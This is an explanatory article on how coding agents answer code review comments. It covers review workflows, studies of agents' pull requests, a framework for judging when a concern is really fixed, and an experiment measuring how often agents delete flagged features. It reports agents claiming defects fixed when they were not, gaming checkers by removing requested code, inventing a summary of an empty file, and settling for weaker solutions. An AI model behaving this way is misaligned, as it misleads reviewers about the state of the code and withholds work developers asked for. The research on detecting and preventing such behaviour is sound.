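# When coding agents answer review comments without fixing the defect

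## How code written by agents is reviewed and revised

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands with little supervision. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Most software teams require code review before new code goes into their product, whoever wrote it. In code review, someone other than the author reads the code and comments on whatever looks wrong, and the author revises it until the reviewer has no more objections. When the author is an agent, it can also make the revisions itself by reading the reviewer's written comment, changing the code and reporting back. The agent may fix the defect, or it may respond in a way that seems to answer the comment but leaves the defect in place.

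Agents now write a large share of the code that waits for review. In September 2026, 110 million pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting site, began with an agent's draft (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). That was about six times the number in March. Over those six months, the agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%.

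### The parts of a pull request

A project's code is kept in a repository, a collection of files together with the full history of their changes. To change the code, a programmer works on a separate line of development, called a branch, and saves the work there in commits. Each commit is a set of edits with a short message describing it. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a request to merge the branch into the main version. The pull request stays open during review, and the programmer can keep adding commits to it. A revision is the complete state of the code after a set of edits.

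Reviewers usually read the diff rather than whole files. A diff compares two revisions line by line, marking deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. A reviewer who objects to a line can click on it and write an inline comment, which stays attached to that place in the diff. Replies appear below the comment as a thread.

GitHub can label a review thread resolved or a comment outdated, but neither label shows that anyone fixed the defect. A thread is resolved when someone clicks "Resolve conversation", which collapses it on the page. According to GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request*, the person who opened the pull request and anyone with write access to the repository can do this, so the code's author can close a reviewer's thread. A comment becomes outdated when the lines it cites change for any reason.

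### One change in two rounds

Suppose an online shop wants to show the average customer rating on each product page. An agent takes the task and opens a pull request with a single commit. The diff contains a new function, written in the language Python:

```diff
+def average_rating(ratings):
+    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

In another file the agent has added one line that prints "Average rating:" followed by the result. The reviewer comments on the second line of the function. A product that nobody has rated yet has an empty list of ratings, so the program divides by zero and the page fails to load. That failure is the concern, the thing the comment is about, as distinct from the wording of the comment or the line it hangs on. The agent pushes a second commit:

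```diff
 def average_rating(ratings):
-    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
+    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings) if ratings else None
```

The function now returns `None`, which means "no value" in Python, when the list is empty. The agent replies in the thread that it has handled the empty case, and the comment becomes outdated because the cited line has changed. This completes one round of review, which consists of a comment and a new revision.

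The reviewer now opens the page of an unrated product, which loads but shows "Average rating: None". The reviewer writes another comment, on the line that prints the text. In a third commit, the agent makes the page print "No ratings yet" for such products and adds a test, a short program that builds the page for an unrated product and fails if the wrong words appear. The reviewer looks at the page once more, resolves both threads, approves the pull request and merges it. The changes fix both problems, and products with ratings still show their average. The platform did not require the reviewer to open the page, which was the slowest part of the reviewer's work.

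### Who comments, and how a comment reaches the agent

Copilot's coding agent takes its instructions from comments, but since August 2025 it has acted only on those that mention it by name and come from someone with write access, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). People can therefore discuss the code without triggering the agent. The agent edits the code in its own cloud environment, where it can run the project's tests before it sends anything back, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). It then adds its commits to the same branch and, by default, asks for a new review. Reviewers with several objections do better to submit them together, because otherwise the agent may start on the first comment before they have written the rest.

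Some of the objections come from programs that apply fixed rules. A linter checks code for things like unused variables and forbidden constructions. Continuous integration (CI) builds the project, runs its tests on a new revision, and reports a pass or a failure beside the pull request. GitHub does not start these automated runs by default for commits from Copilot.

Another language model can also review the code. GitHub sells a reviewer called Copilot code review, and its comments include a button that sends them to the coding agent. Since May 2026 developers have been able to send a batch of comments at once (*Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). In August GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own agent. Models can therefore write, review and revise the code, while a person chooses which comments to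 pass along. In repositories that adopt coding agents, automated review has already overtaken human review, according to work by He and colleagues cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). But across 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted suggestions from human reviewers more often than those from AI reviewers.

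### How much human review agents' code receives

Many of the published figures come from a single dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by the five agents named above, from 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. For a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, it also includes the comments, reviews and commits. That subset covers 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. Its pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025 (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026).

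According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex accounts for 21,799 of the pull requests in the subset, nearly two-thirds. Copilot accounts for 4,970, Devin for 4,827, Cursor for 1,541 and Claude Code for 459. An average over the whole subset therefore mostly reflects Codex as people used it in mid-2025. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that some agents of that time could not respond to review comments at all.

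*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined all 33,596 of these pull requests and found no recorded review on 61.38%. Agents alone had reviewed about another 23%, and the remaining 15.9% showed some visible human participation. These figures rely on recorded comments and reviews, so they miss maintainers who read a change closely and merged it without commenting.

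Duma and colleagues found that the difference nearly vanished in repositories that had received pull requests from both agents and humans. People visibly took part in 30.1% of 9,616 agent pull requests there and in 30.8% of 5,574 human ones. The low overall figure for agents is therefore weak evidence that people accept agents' code without review, and probably owes a lot to the kind of project in which agents were busiest. The content of people's comments did differ. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by humans.

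In later data, more agent pull requests receive human review. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the full histories up to February 2026 of 2,860 repositories, all with at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and humans. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which had held steady at about 14%.

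Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even when the only human in the discussion is its author, so a second person has not necessarily examined it. For agents' work, the author is generally the developer who launched the agent. Averaged over projects and over the whole period, the author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if such developers are defined as independent reviewers of the agent's work, and less if they are defined as authors checking their own. The 12% and the figures from Duma and colleagues cannot be read as one trend, because the latter cover every pull request in the subset, merged or not.

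### How often projects turn the code down

The most quoted rejection figure, 46.41%, is for bug fixes. It comes from *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), by Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, which covers the 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in the curated AIDev subset, all from the same months of 2024 and 2025. Projects had closed 1,497 of them without merging. The researchers excluded Codex, the largest contributor, because they could not reliably establish what it had contributed to each fix.

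Some of the pull requests counted as rejected were closed for reasons other than bad code. The three researchers read a random sample of 306 of these closed pull requests and found no clear reason for 151 of the closures. The project's software had automatically closed 53 after a period of inactivity, another change had replaced 18, and the agent had broken down or become unreachable in 23. Failed builds or tests accounted for 21. Only 31, about a tenth of the sample, were closed because of problems with the implementation, mostly an incorrect fix or a wrong approach. The true share of bad code could be a good deal higher, since half the sample is unexplained, but the 46.41% figure does not measure how often agents' fixes were wrong.

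A second manual analysis is consistent with these findings. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 of 9,799 closed AIDev pull requests. The 9,799 came from repositories with at least 500 stars and excluded pull requests on which only bots had commented. Of the 353 rejected pull requests inspected, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

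Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% had no observable cycle of feedback and revision. In 28 (7.7%), a reviewer gave feedback and the agent alone revised the code; in another 28, the reviewer also added commits. Exchanges like the one in the shop example were therefore fairly rare among merged work in 2025, and their frequency varied greatly by product. Copilot accounted for 13 of the 28 feedback cycles in 49 merged pull requests, while Codex had none in 167. Figures on how agents respond to comments therefore come from a small and unrepresentative part of their work.

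### Why reviewers go by what they can see

Programmers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on code review, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), an essay which argues that agents should take over the job entirely. Agents reduce the effort needed to produce changes, but the time available to review them does not increase to match. In 391 Java repositories that *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined, the median pull request written with an agent's help altered 93 lines of code, compared with 52 for human-written ones. The median time to merge was still shorter for the agent-assisted pull requests, at 0.6 hours compared with 9.7. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, summarises a large comparison in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

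Some evidence suggests that reviewers look less closely as they get used to agents. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Inline comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a longer queue. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period. However, they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

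Reviewers cannot see how an agent arrived at its code or what it checked along the way, so they rely on the pull request. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents said their willingness to review AI-written work depended on whether the pull request had a limited scope, a stated rationale, and evidence of testing, and whether the contributor responded to feedback.

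Reviewers are even more tempted to rely on such signs in a second round. A reviewer who left eight comments yesterday and wants to confirm eight repairs in a new revision has to recall what was wrong in each case, find where that code is now, read it again and perhaps run it. The page also shows folded threads, "outdated" labels, a reply under each comment naming the commit that dealt with it, and a row of passed checks. Reading these takes a minute, and other pull requests are waiting. Relying on them is usually safe with a careful human colleague, who has normally checked the code before writing "fixed".

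## What it means to address a review comment

In the shop example, the reviewer's first comment cited one line of a function, but the objection was to a page that failed to load. An agent can rewrite that line without fixing the page, and it can also fix the page by changing other code. To judge a response, a reviewer needs a statement of what must be true of the code before the objection is resolved, and that statement has to stay the same while the code changes.

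### A concern and its status

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives a formal definition in which a concern has three parts. The intent is what the reviewer wants to be true of the program, the anchor is the set of lines the comment cites, and r0 is the revision the reviewer commented on. Later revisions are r1, r2 and so on. In the shop example, the intent is that the page for an unrated product loads, the anchor is the line that divides by the number of ratings, and r0 is the agent's first commit.

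Alenezi makes the intent testable by turning it into a list of checks, small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. The list begins with the reviewer's own example. It also holds related cases that the comment covers without spelling them out, and ordinary cases that must keep working. A check can pass, fail, or turn out not to apply because the revision no longer contains the thing it tests. The status of the concern at a given revision follows from the results:

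- undetermined, if at least one check does not apply;
- fixed, if every check passes;
- present, in all other cases.

Since the list includes ordinary cases, a revision that corrects the reported fault but breaks normal use of the function still has the status "present". The status is "fixed" only when the concern is gone and the intended feature works.

A concern recurs at a revision if it is present there and was fixed at some earlier one. A concern therefore has a separate status at each revision, and "this is fixed" is incomplete without a named revision. A thread on a review platform, however, has a single state that carries over from each revision to the next.

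Outside an experiment, nobody has the complete list of checks. A reviewer writes a sentence or two, and anyone who wants to test the result has to write checks from that. A witness is an executable check, written from a review comment, that fails while the concern is present. A witness for one example may pass while other cases covered by the same comment still fail.

Many comments have no possible witness. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI-written review comments from 341 Python projects by subject. Documentation accounted for 19.8% of the resolved comments from Copilot's reviewer, and no program can easily test whether an explanation has become clear. For the reviewers from Cursor and Codex, about 88% of resolved comments were about functional defects, for which a witness may be possible. The three statuses still apply to a comment on a muddled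 explanation, but a person has to assign them by reading.

### One comment over five revisions

Alenezi's running example is a function called `parse_quantity`, which turns text such as `'7'` into a number. At r0 the reviewer points out that `parse_quantity('-3')` returns -3 and that non-positive quantities must raise an error, which means zero must too.

At r1 the agent reformats the cited line, and the function behaves as before. At r2 it adds a guard, which might look like this:

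```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    value = int(text)
    if value < 0:
        raise ValueError("quantity must be positive")
    return value
```

The reviewer's example now raises an error, but zero still gets through. At r3 the agent moves the test into a helper, a small function that other code can call, and corrects the boundary:

```python
def require_positive(value):
    if value <= 0:
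        raise ValueError("quantity must be positive")
    return value
```

At r4 somebody edits the helper, `<= 0` becomes `< 0`, and the function accepts zero again.

| Revision | `'-3'` | `'0'` | `'7'` | Comment on GitHub | True status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0, original code | accepted | accepted | accepted | current | present |
| r1, reformatting | accepted | accepted | accepted | outdated | present |
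| r2, guard against negatives | error | accepted | accepted | outdated | present |
| r3, correct helper | error | error | accepted | outdated | fixed |
| r4, weakened helper | error | accepted | accepted | outdated | present (recurrence) |

The label changes once, at r1, when nothing has improved. It depends only on the exact line that anchors the comment, according to GitHub's *Precision review comment outdating* (2018). On GitLab, a competing platform that calls pull requests merge requests, a project can choose to have threads resolve automatically when new commits change the lines they describe, according to GitLab's *Merge requests*. With that setting on, the reformatting at r1 would resolve the thread.

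A reviewer who tries the original example again does only slightly better. `parse_quantity('-3')` raises an error from r2 onwards, so this reviewer accepts the code one revision too early and misses the recurrence at r4. Running three inputs, `'-3'`, `'0'` and `'7'`, at every revision is enough to get the right answer each time. But little at r4 would prompt anyone to run them, because the edit removes a single character from the helper and doesn't change `parse_quantity`, the function the comment was about.

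### How closure and repair come apart

Alenezi lists nine ways that closing a comment can diverge from repairing the code. The example contains four of them, and the table applies all nine to `parse_quantity`.

| Divergence | How it could happen here | True status |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic edit | The agent reformats the cited line (r1) | present |
| Partial fix | The reviewer's example raises an error, but zero does not (r2) | present |
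| Relocated fix | The correct test is in a helper, away from the cited line (r3) | fixed |
| Inline regression | A later rewrite of `parse_quantity` drops the test | present again |
| Remote regression | Someone weakens the helper (r4) | present again |
| Configuration regression | A constant that sets the minimum quantity changes from 1 to 0 | present again |
| Contract change | `parse_quantity` gets a new name, so the old checks cannot run | undetermined |
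| Invalid concern | The reviewer misread the code | no defect to repair |
| Obsolete concern | The shop changes its rules and now wants negative quantities | no longer applies |

Alenezi shows that when a method labels a concern fixed although it is still present, at least one of three causes is responsible. The first is that nobody ran a check, as when a person or program trusts the outdated label. The second is that the checks were too weak to represent the comment, which must be the case if they passed on the current code. The third is that the checks ran on an older revision and something they depended on has since changed, so the result is stale. These causes need different remedies. Alenezi's procedure REVAL reruns checks when relevant code changes, but rerunning a weak check only repeats the wrong answer.

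Alenezi constructed the revision histories from small Python programs, so they show that these divergences are possible but not how common they are on GitHub. Resolution rates also call for caution, because Cynthia and colleagues count a comment as resolved when someone has marked its thread that way. By that measure, 72.9% of the comments by Copilot's reviewer were resolved, but an unknown part of that figure could be cosmetic edits and partial fixes. The measure also undercounts accepted suggestions. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a pull request's author had answered an AI reviewer's comment. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the suggestion, usually with a reply such as "Fixed" or "Done", but nobody had marked the thread as resolved.

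A superficial response is a revision that looks like an answer to a comment but does not repair the defect. A revision looks like an answer if the cited lines have changed or disappeared, the reply presents the matter as settled, or the thread is closed, provided that nothing tells the reviewer the concern remains. The cosmetic edit at r1 and the partial fix at r2 are both superficial responses. The relocated fix is a real repair, although someone who reads the cited lines in a hurry may mistake it for an evasion. Revision r4 is a recurrence, because the agent answered the comment at r3 and a later edit undid that work. After a renaming, the revision cannot be judged until someone updates the checks to use the new name.

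### Cases that strain the definition

Sometimes the reviewer wants code deleted. In one of the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues describe, an AI reviewer flagged an unnecessary use of `sudo`, the command that runs a program with administrator rights, and the developer agreed and acted on the comment. Removing `sudo` is a repair because it wasn't needed. Removing `parse_quantity` would also stop negative quantities from being accepted, but the program could no longer parse any quantity. Alenezi's formula returns "undetermined" for that deletion because the checks have nothing left to test. That result is too lenient for an agent that has deleted requested work.

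Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, distinguishes repair from removal more strictly. In an experiment with defects planted in pull requests, Wynter sorts the results into "repaired", "feature removed" and "not repaired". A result counts as removal if the defects are gone but a non-test file that the pull request added is missing or contains only remnants such as comments and import lines. Two of the pull requests existed to rename something, so restoring the old name also counted as removing the feature. Wynter added the rules on emptied files and restored names after looking over scored results, and they moved nine runs out of the "repaired" group. Because a file can still contain code but no longer work, Wynter also built the repaired versions and checked that each kept its feature. This classification assumes that the feature was wanted, which was always true in the experiment. In an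 ordinary project, the reviewer has to check the task description or ask.

Review comments can be wrong. In 67 of the 470 discussions, the developer rejected the suggestion as incorrect, four times because the AI reviewer had invented something that was not in the code. In another 12, the developer answered that the code already handled the problem, once with the reply "4 lines above is the check". In 112 more, the developer said the choice was deliberate. These are the developers' own accounts, and some may be mistaken. But if a comment is wrong, an agent that leaves the code alone and explains why has responded properly. Alenezi marks such a concern "invalid" and never counts it as a repair, so it doesn't inflate an agent's success rate.

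A requirement can also lapse during the review. Suppose the shop starts recording returned goods as negative quantities. The comment on `parse_quantity('-3')` was right when the reviewer wrote it, but following it now would introduce a defect. Alenezi leaves it to people to judge a comment "invalid" or "obsolete". That seems sensible when an agent wrote the code, because otherwise the agent could dismiss any comment by declaring that it no longer applies.

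In 25 of the 470 discussions, the developer accepted the point but openly postponed the work; one wrote that it "will be addressed in a follow-up PR". The concern remains, but the response is not superficial because the developer doesn't hide this. The thread may still be marked resolved. When a GitLab user moves a thread into a new issue, an entry in the project's list of open tasks, GitLab marks the thread resolved and links it to the issue. On GitHub, people who resolve a comment by Copilot's reviewer have been able to pick a reason since August 2026: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". A count of resolved threads therefore includes threads closed for any of these reasons.

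Ambiguous comments are harder, because the definition depends on the reviewer's intent, which the comment may not fully express. Alenezi measured the problem by having an AI agent write a second set of acceptance checks from the comments and the original code, without seeing the existing checks. The two sets gave different results for 92 of 1,284 combinations of concern and revision, or about 7%, and the differences were concentrated in three of the twelve comments. In one, the reviewer asked for e-mail addresses with a "dotted domain", which leaves unclear whether a domain that merely ends in a dot qualifies. In another, the reviewer complained that a function swallowed all errors, but did not say whether errors that retrying cannot fix should still lead to a retry. If an agent adopts one reasonable reading and says which one, its response is not superficial, though the reviewer may prefer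 the other reading and ask for another round. The guard at r2 cannot be defended this way, since "non-positive" plainly includes zero.

The cited line may also stay unchanged after a complete fix. The agent in the shop could have prevented the division by zero by adding two lines above the cited one that return early when the list of ratings is empty. The cited line would then be harmless but unchanged, so under its rule GitHub would not mark the comment as outdated. In Alenezi's histories, this happened in 41 of the 561 states in which the concern was fixed. A reviewer who expects the cited line to change would send back a correct fix.

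### Honest failure, false reports and gaming

Whether a response is superficial does not depend on what the agent was trying to do, so calling it superficial does not accuse the agent of anything. The agent that wrote the guard at r2 may have overlooked zero. If it replies "Fixed", its revision is still a superficial response, because the reviewer is in the same position whatever the reason for the gap. If it replies "Negative values now raise an error; zero is still accepted", the same code is an honest, incomplete attempt, and the reviewer knows what remains to be done.

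A false report and a superficial response are different faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, use "unfaithful reporting" for an agent's false or unsupported claims about its own actions and results. They found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) sampled from conversations between developers and agents. In one conversation, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist before anything needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded any instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made a real edit, but the defect remained and the report was false, so this was both a superficial response and an unfaithful report. An agent that repairs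 a defect but claims to have run tests it never ran has only reported unfaithfully. If an agent pushes a cosmetic edit without replying, it makes no false statement, but the edit still makes the comment outdated.

Deception is a stronger charge than either, because it requires that the agent had reason to know the concern remained and stated the opposite in order to mislead. Neither a diff nor a false sentence in a reply is enough to show that. The agent in the database conversation found its own mistake once the user challenged it, which is at least as consistent with carelessness as with deceit.

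Specification gaming also overlaps with superficial responses. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function, the rule or program that grades the work, but that developers or users did not intend. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to summarise an article whose file was empty, and it invented a summary because the grading program checked little more than the format. Wynter applies the idea to an agent that removes a feature to clear a checker's finding, which satisfies the checker but defeats the developer's purpose. Such a deletion is both gaming and a superficial response. A cosmetic edit is superficial but not gaming if the checker runs again and reports the same violation, because the edit gains nothing. The same edit would score perfectly,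 and so count as gaming, if the grade were the number of outdated comments.

Some responses fall between an honest slip and a knowing evasion. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe agents that consider a solution which meets a requirement, then settle for one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. One agent had to write a function that repairs the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had converted correctly. It first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, but then chose to merge everything, which could overwrite good fields. It noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types: the agent reinterprets the requirement, assumes that some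 of the cases it covers will not arise, accepts a weaker version as good enough, or sees a conflict with another requirement. An agent that left zero out of the guard at r2 because "nobody orders zero items" would fit the second type. A reviewer who saw only the diff could not distinguish that agent from one that had never thought of zero.

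## Deleting the flagged code instead of repairing it

An agent can always end a reviewer's objection by deleting the flagged code. If the purpose of the pull request was to add that code, the deletion also removes the feature, and the reviewer is left with an outdated comment on a defect that no longer exists. Wynter's experiment, the source of the distinction between repair and removal, is the fullest measurement of how often agents do this. Wynter also tested a way to prevent removals.

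### Thirty pull requests and three models

Wynter used copies of ten open-source projects and 30 pull requests, each adding a small, plausible feature in the project's own style. Eleven of the pull requests were in C++, nine in Rust, six in Python, two in TypeScript and two in Java. Five were correct and served as controls. The other 25 contained 31 planted defects, most of which broke a project rule but would not have crashed the program.

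In three of the 25 cases, the defect was visible from the code alone. For example, a function had a new name but its callers still used the old one. Eight cases broke a convention, such as a ban on printing to the console from certain files. Nine broke a rule about which parts of the project may depend on which, or a rule that every new command must have a test. The remaining five combined two or three defects in separate files.

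The Claude models Haiku 4.5 (small), Sonnet 5.5 (medium) and Fable 5.1 (large) worked on the pull requests in Claude Code without supervision. They could edit files and run commands but had no compiler or other build tools, so they could not check that their code worked.

In one set of runs, the agent worked alone, with instructions to review the pull request against the project's conventions and structure, fix any problems it introduced, and keep the change minimal. In another set, the agent received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that had each project's rules. Like a good review comment, each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no finished code. If any findings were still open after the agent's first attempt, it got one more session.

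CodeAssure also issues a finding when an agent removes a file that the pull request added. In a further set of runs, Wynter turned this deletion check off and changed nothing else. Each model went through each pull request five times in each of the three set-ups, for a total of 1,350 runs. Of these, 125 per model and set-up were on defective pull requests.

A scoring program then sorted the final code into Wynter's three outcomes. It scored a run as "feature removed" if the defects were gone but a file added by the pull request was missing or empty. It scored a run as "not repaired" if any defect remained, even if the agent had also deleted files, so the "feature removed" counts omit some deletions. The last column of the table counts only the repairs that also compiled and kept their feature.

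| Model and set-up | Repaired | Feature removed | Not repaired | Defect gone | Repaired and passed the build check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, alone | 35 | 13 | 77 | 38% | 26% |
| Haiku, findings, deletion check off | 89 | 19 | 17 | 86% | 54% |
| Haiku, findings, deletion check on | 107 | 7 | 11 | 91% | 69% |
| Sonnet, alone | 59 | 31 | 35 | 72% | 46% |
| Sonnet, findings, deletion check off | 92 | 29 | 4 | 97% | 70% |
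| Sonnet, findings, deletion check on | 118 | 2 | 5 | 96% | 90% |
| Fable, alone | 56 | 44 | 25 | 80% | 45% |
| Fable, findings, deletion check off | 108 | 17 | 0 | 100% | 85% |
| Fable, findings, deletion check on | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 93% |

### Why counting vanished defects misleads

When Fable worked alone, the planted defects were gone at the end of 100 of its 125 runs, so a metric based only on whether the defects were gone would score it 80%. But Fable had removed the feature in 44 of those 100 runs, which leaves 56 repairs, a rate of 45%. The same metric puts Fable well ahead of Sonnet, which scores 72%, even though Sonnet made about as many repairs, with 59.

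Most deletions occurred where a pull request broke an architectural or process rule or contained several defects. In the rule-breaking cases, Fable removed the feature in 24 of 45 runs and repaired it in 13. The defect was usually in a new file, so deleting the file was the shortest way to fix what the pull request had introduced. Deletion also kept the diff small, in line with the instruction to keep the change minimal.

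Haiku left at least one defect in place in 77 runs, probably because it had not worked out the project's rule. An agent that has not noticed a violation has no reason to delete the code, so Haiku's 13 removals are not evidence of restraint. Among runs in which the defects disappeared, removals made up 27% for Haiku, 34% for Sonnet and 44% for Fable.

Tests of security fixes have a similar weakness, according to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026). Benchmarks for these fixes commonly accept a patch if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects, all cases where the original developers had added a test along with their fix. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models tested, stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' test in only 60.7%. About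 a third of its crash-stopping patches failed that test.

One of the bugs was in `range()`, a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was an empty list. A patch can prevent the crash by raising an error just beforehand whenever an endpoint is not text, and PHP's existing tests still pass. But the patched function also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text and should work in PHP, so the patch removes part of what the function does without deleting the function itself. Le and colleagues list disabling a feature as one of the outcomes that a crash test wrongly counts as a fix. Their "one in three" does not measure how often this happened, because they did not count these cases and a patch can fail the developers' test for other reasons.

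Automated repair programs were already deleting code to pass tests before language models took over the work. One of them, Kali, can only remove or skip code. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) ran a Java version of it on 1,918 failed builds, each with a single failing test. For 52 builds, the program found a deletion that made all the tests pass. Only two of the 52 had a correct deletion, meaning one with the same effect as the developers' own fix. One incorrect deletion removed the line that set the headers of a web request. The request then returned the expected status code, which was all the test checked.

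Blind deletion rarely got past a test suite in that experiment, but unsupervised agents did it far more often in Wynter's. The kind of check probably explains some of the difference. A test usually calls the code it covers and fails if that code is missing. Most of the rules in Wynter's projects were prohibitions, which deleted code cannot break. Deleting a new command even satisfies the rule that every new command needs a test.

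### What the deletion check changed

The agents still deleted features when told exactly what was wrong and where. With these findings but no deletion check, Haiku removed the feature in 19 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17. With the check on, the numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0. Only the check differed between the two sets of runs, so it probably caused the drop. The share of runs in which the defects were gone barely changed, so the agents mostly repaired the code they would otherwise have removed.

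With the deletion check off, agents removed the flagged code in 14 to 23% of runs, depending on the model. These runs most resemble ordinary code review, where somebody has pointed to a place in the code and explained the objection, and no program checks for deletions. Fable's 35% figure doesn't apply to responses to review comments because it comes from an agent reviewing a change by itself, with no comment to answer.

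Receiving findings made the agents less likely to clear defects by deleting the flagged code. Among runs in which the defects disappeared, the share with removals fell from 27% to 18% for Haiku, from 34% to 24% for Sonnet and from 44% to 14% for Fable. Haiku's number of removals rose from 13 to 19, but it also cleared the defects in 108 runs instead of 48.

The check raised costs because agents needed their second session more often. The number of runs with a second session rose from 33 to 41 for Haiku, from 19 to 46 for Sonnet and from 7 to 18 for Fable. The mean cost per pull request rose by between 13% and 42%, and for Fable it went from $1.22 to $1.73. Sonnet with findings and the check cost $0.17, while Fable working alone cost $0.91 and produced half as many repairs that passed the build check. These prices include use of the models and the checker but not licence fees.

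Nine runs still ended with the flagged code removed when the check was on. In six, CodeAssure reported the deletion, but the agent did not restore the feature in its remaining session. In two, both by Haiku, CodeAssure failed to report the deletion, and Wynter was still looking for the reason. In the ninth, Haiku emptied the file without deleting it, which the check did not cover.

The fall in removals is not quite independent evidence of the check's effect, because the check looks for missing files and the scoring program counts them. An agent that obeys the check will also score well. The share of runs that also passed the build check is a fairer test. The missing-file check raised that share by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet, but only 8 for Fable.

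Five runs on the same pull request tend to have similar results, so 125 runs provide much less information than 125 separate trials. Wynter therefore averaged the runs for each pull request and compared the averages. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the labels "check on" and "check off" were swapped at random within pull requests. It was 0.023 for Haiku and 0.010 for Sonnet, both below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.25 for Fable.

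Fable's result is weak for two reasons. Its removals were concentrated in a few pull requests, and if only four pull requests differ, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however clear the difference. Fable also rewrote files that it would otherwise have deleted, and nine of those rewrites, all in one project, did not compile. The check clearly stopped Fable from deleting files, but it is uncertain whether it led Fable to produce more working code. An agent with a compiler might well have caught those nine failures itself.

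### Features removed from files that survive

The build check covered 851 runs that the scoring program had marked as repaired, including some from the Copilot comparison described below. Seventy-five failed. Fifty of those, all in Rust or C++, did not compile, and four contained stubs, placeholders that do nothing useful. In the other 21, the agent had removed the feature but kept its file.

All 21 cases came from two Python pull requests with the same kind of planted defect. Each pull request added a validator (a function that rejects bad values) to a schema (a class that lists the fields of a record). With the validator, each also added an import from the service layer, where the program does its main work, and the project did not allow such imports in schema files. The agents deleted the validator, and no other part of the program was left to reject the bad values.

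The shop from the earlier example could have the same problem. Suppose a pull request is meant to stop customers from ordering discontinued products, and it does so in the schema for orders. A reviewer objects to the import, and the agent pushes this revision:

```diff
-from services.stock import is_for_sale
-
 class Order(Schema):
     product_id: int
     quantity: int
-
-    @validator("product_id")
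-    def check_for_sale(cls, value):
-        if not is_for_sale(value):
-            raise ValueError("product is discontinued")
-        return value
```

The schema no longer depends on the service layer, as the reviewer asked. The file exists, contains code and compiles. But customers can order discontinued products again, which the pull request was meant to prevent. To fix this, the agent would have to put the same check in code that is allowed to use `is_for_sale`, such as the service that creates orders.

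CodeAssure's deletion check detects only missing files, and it seems to have made no difference here. With the check on, 8 of 70 Python repairs had lost their validator, compared with 13 of 132 across all other set-ups. Wynter proposes extending the check to functions and validators. That would be harder to do well, because the proper repair also removes the validator from the schema file. A check that flagged every missing function would flag good repairs too, unless it could recognise the same behaviour in its new place.

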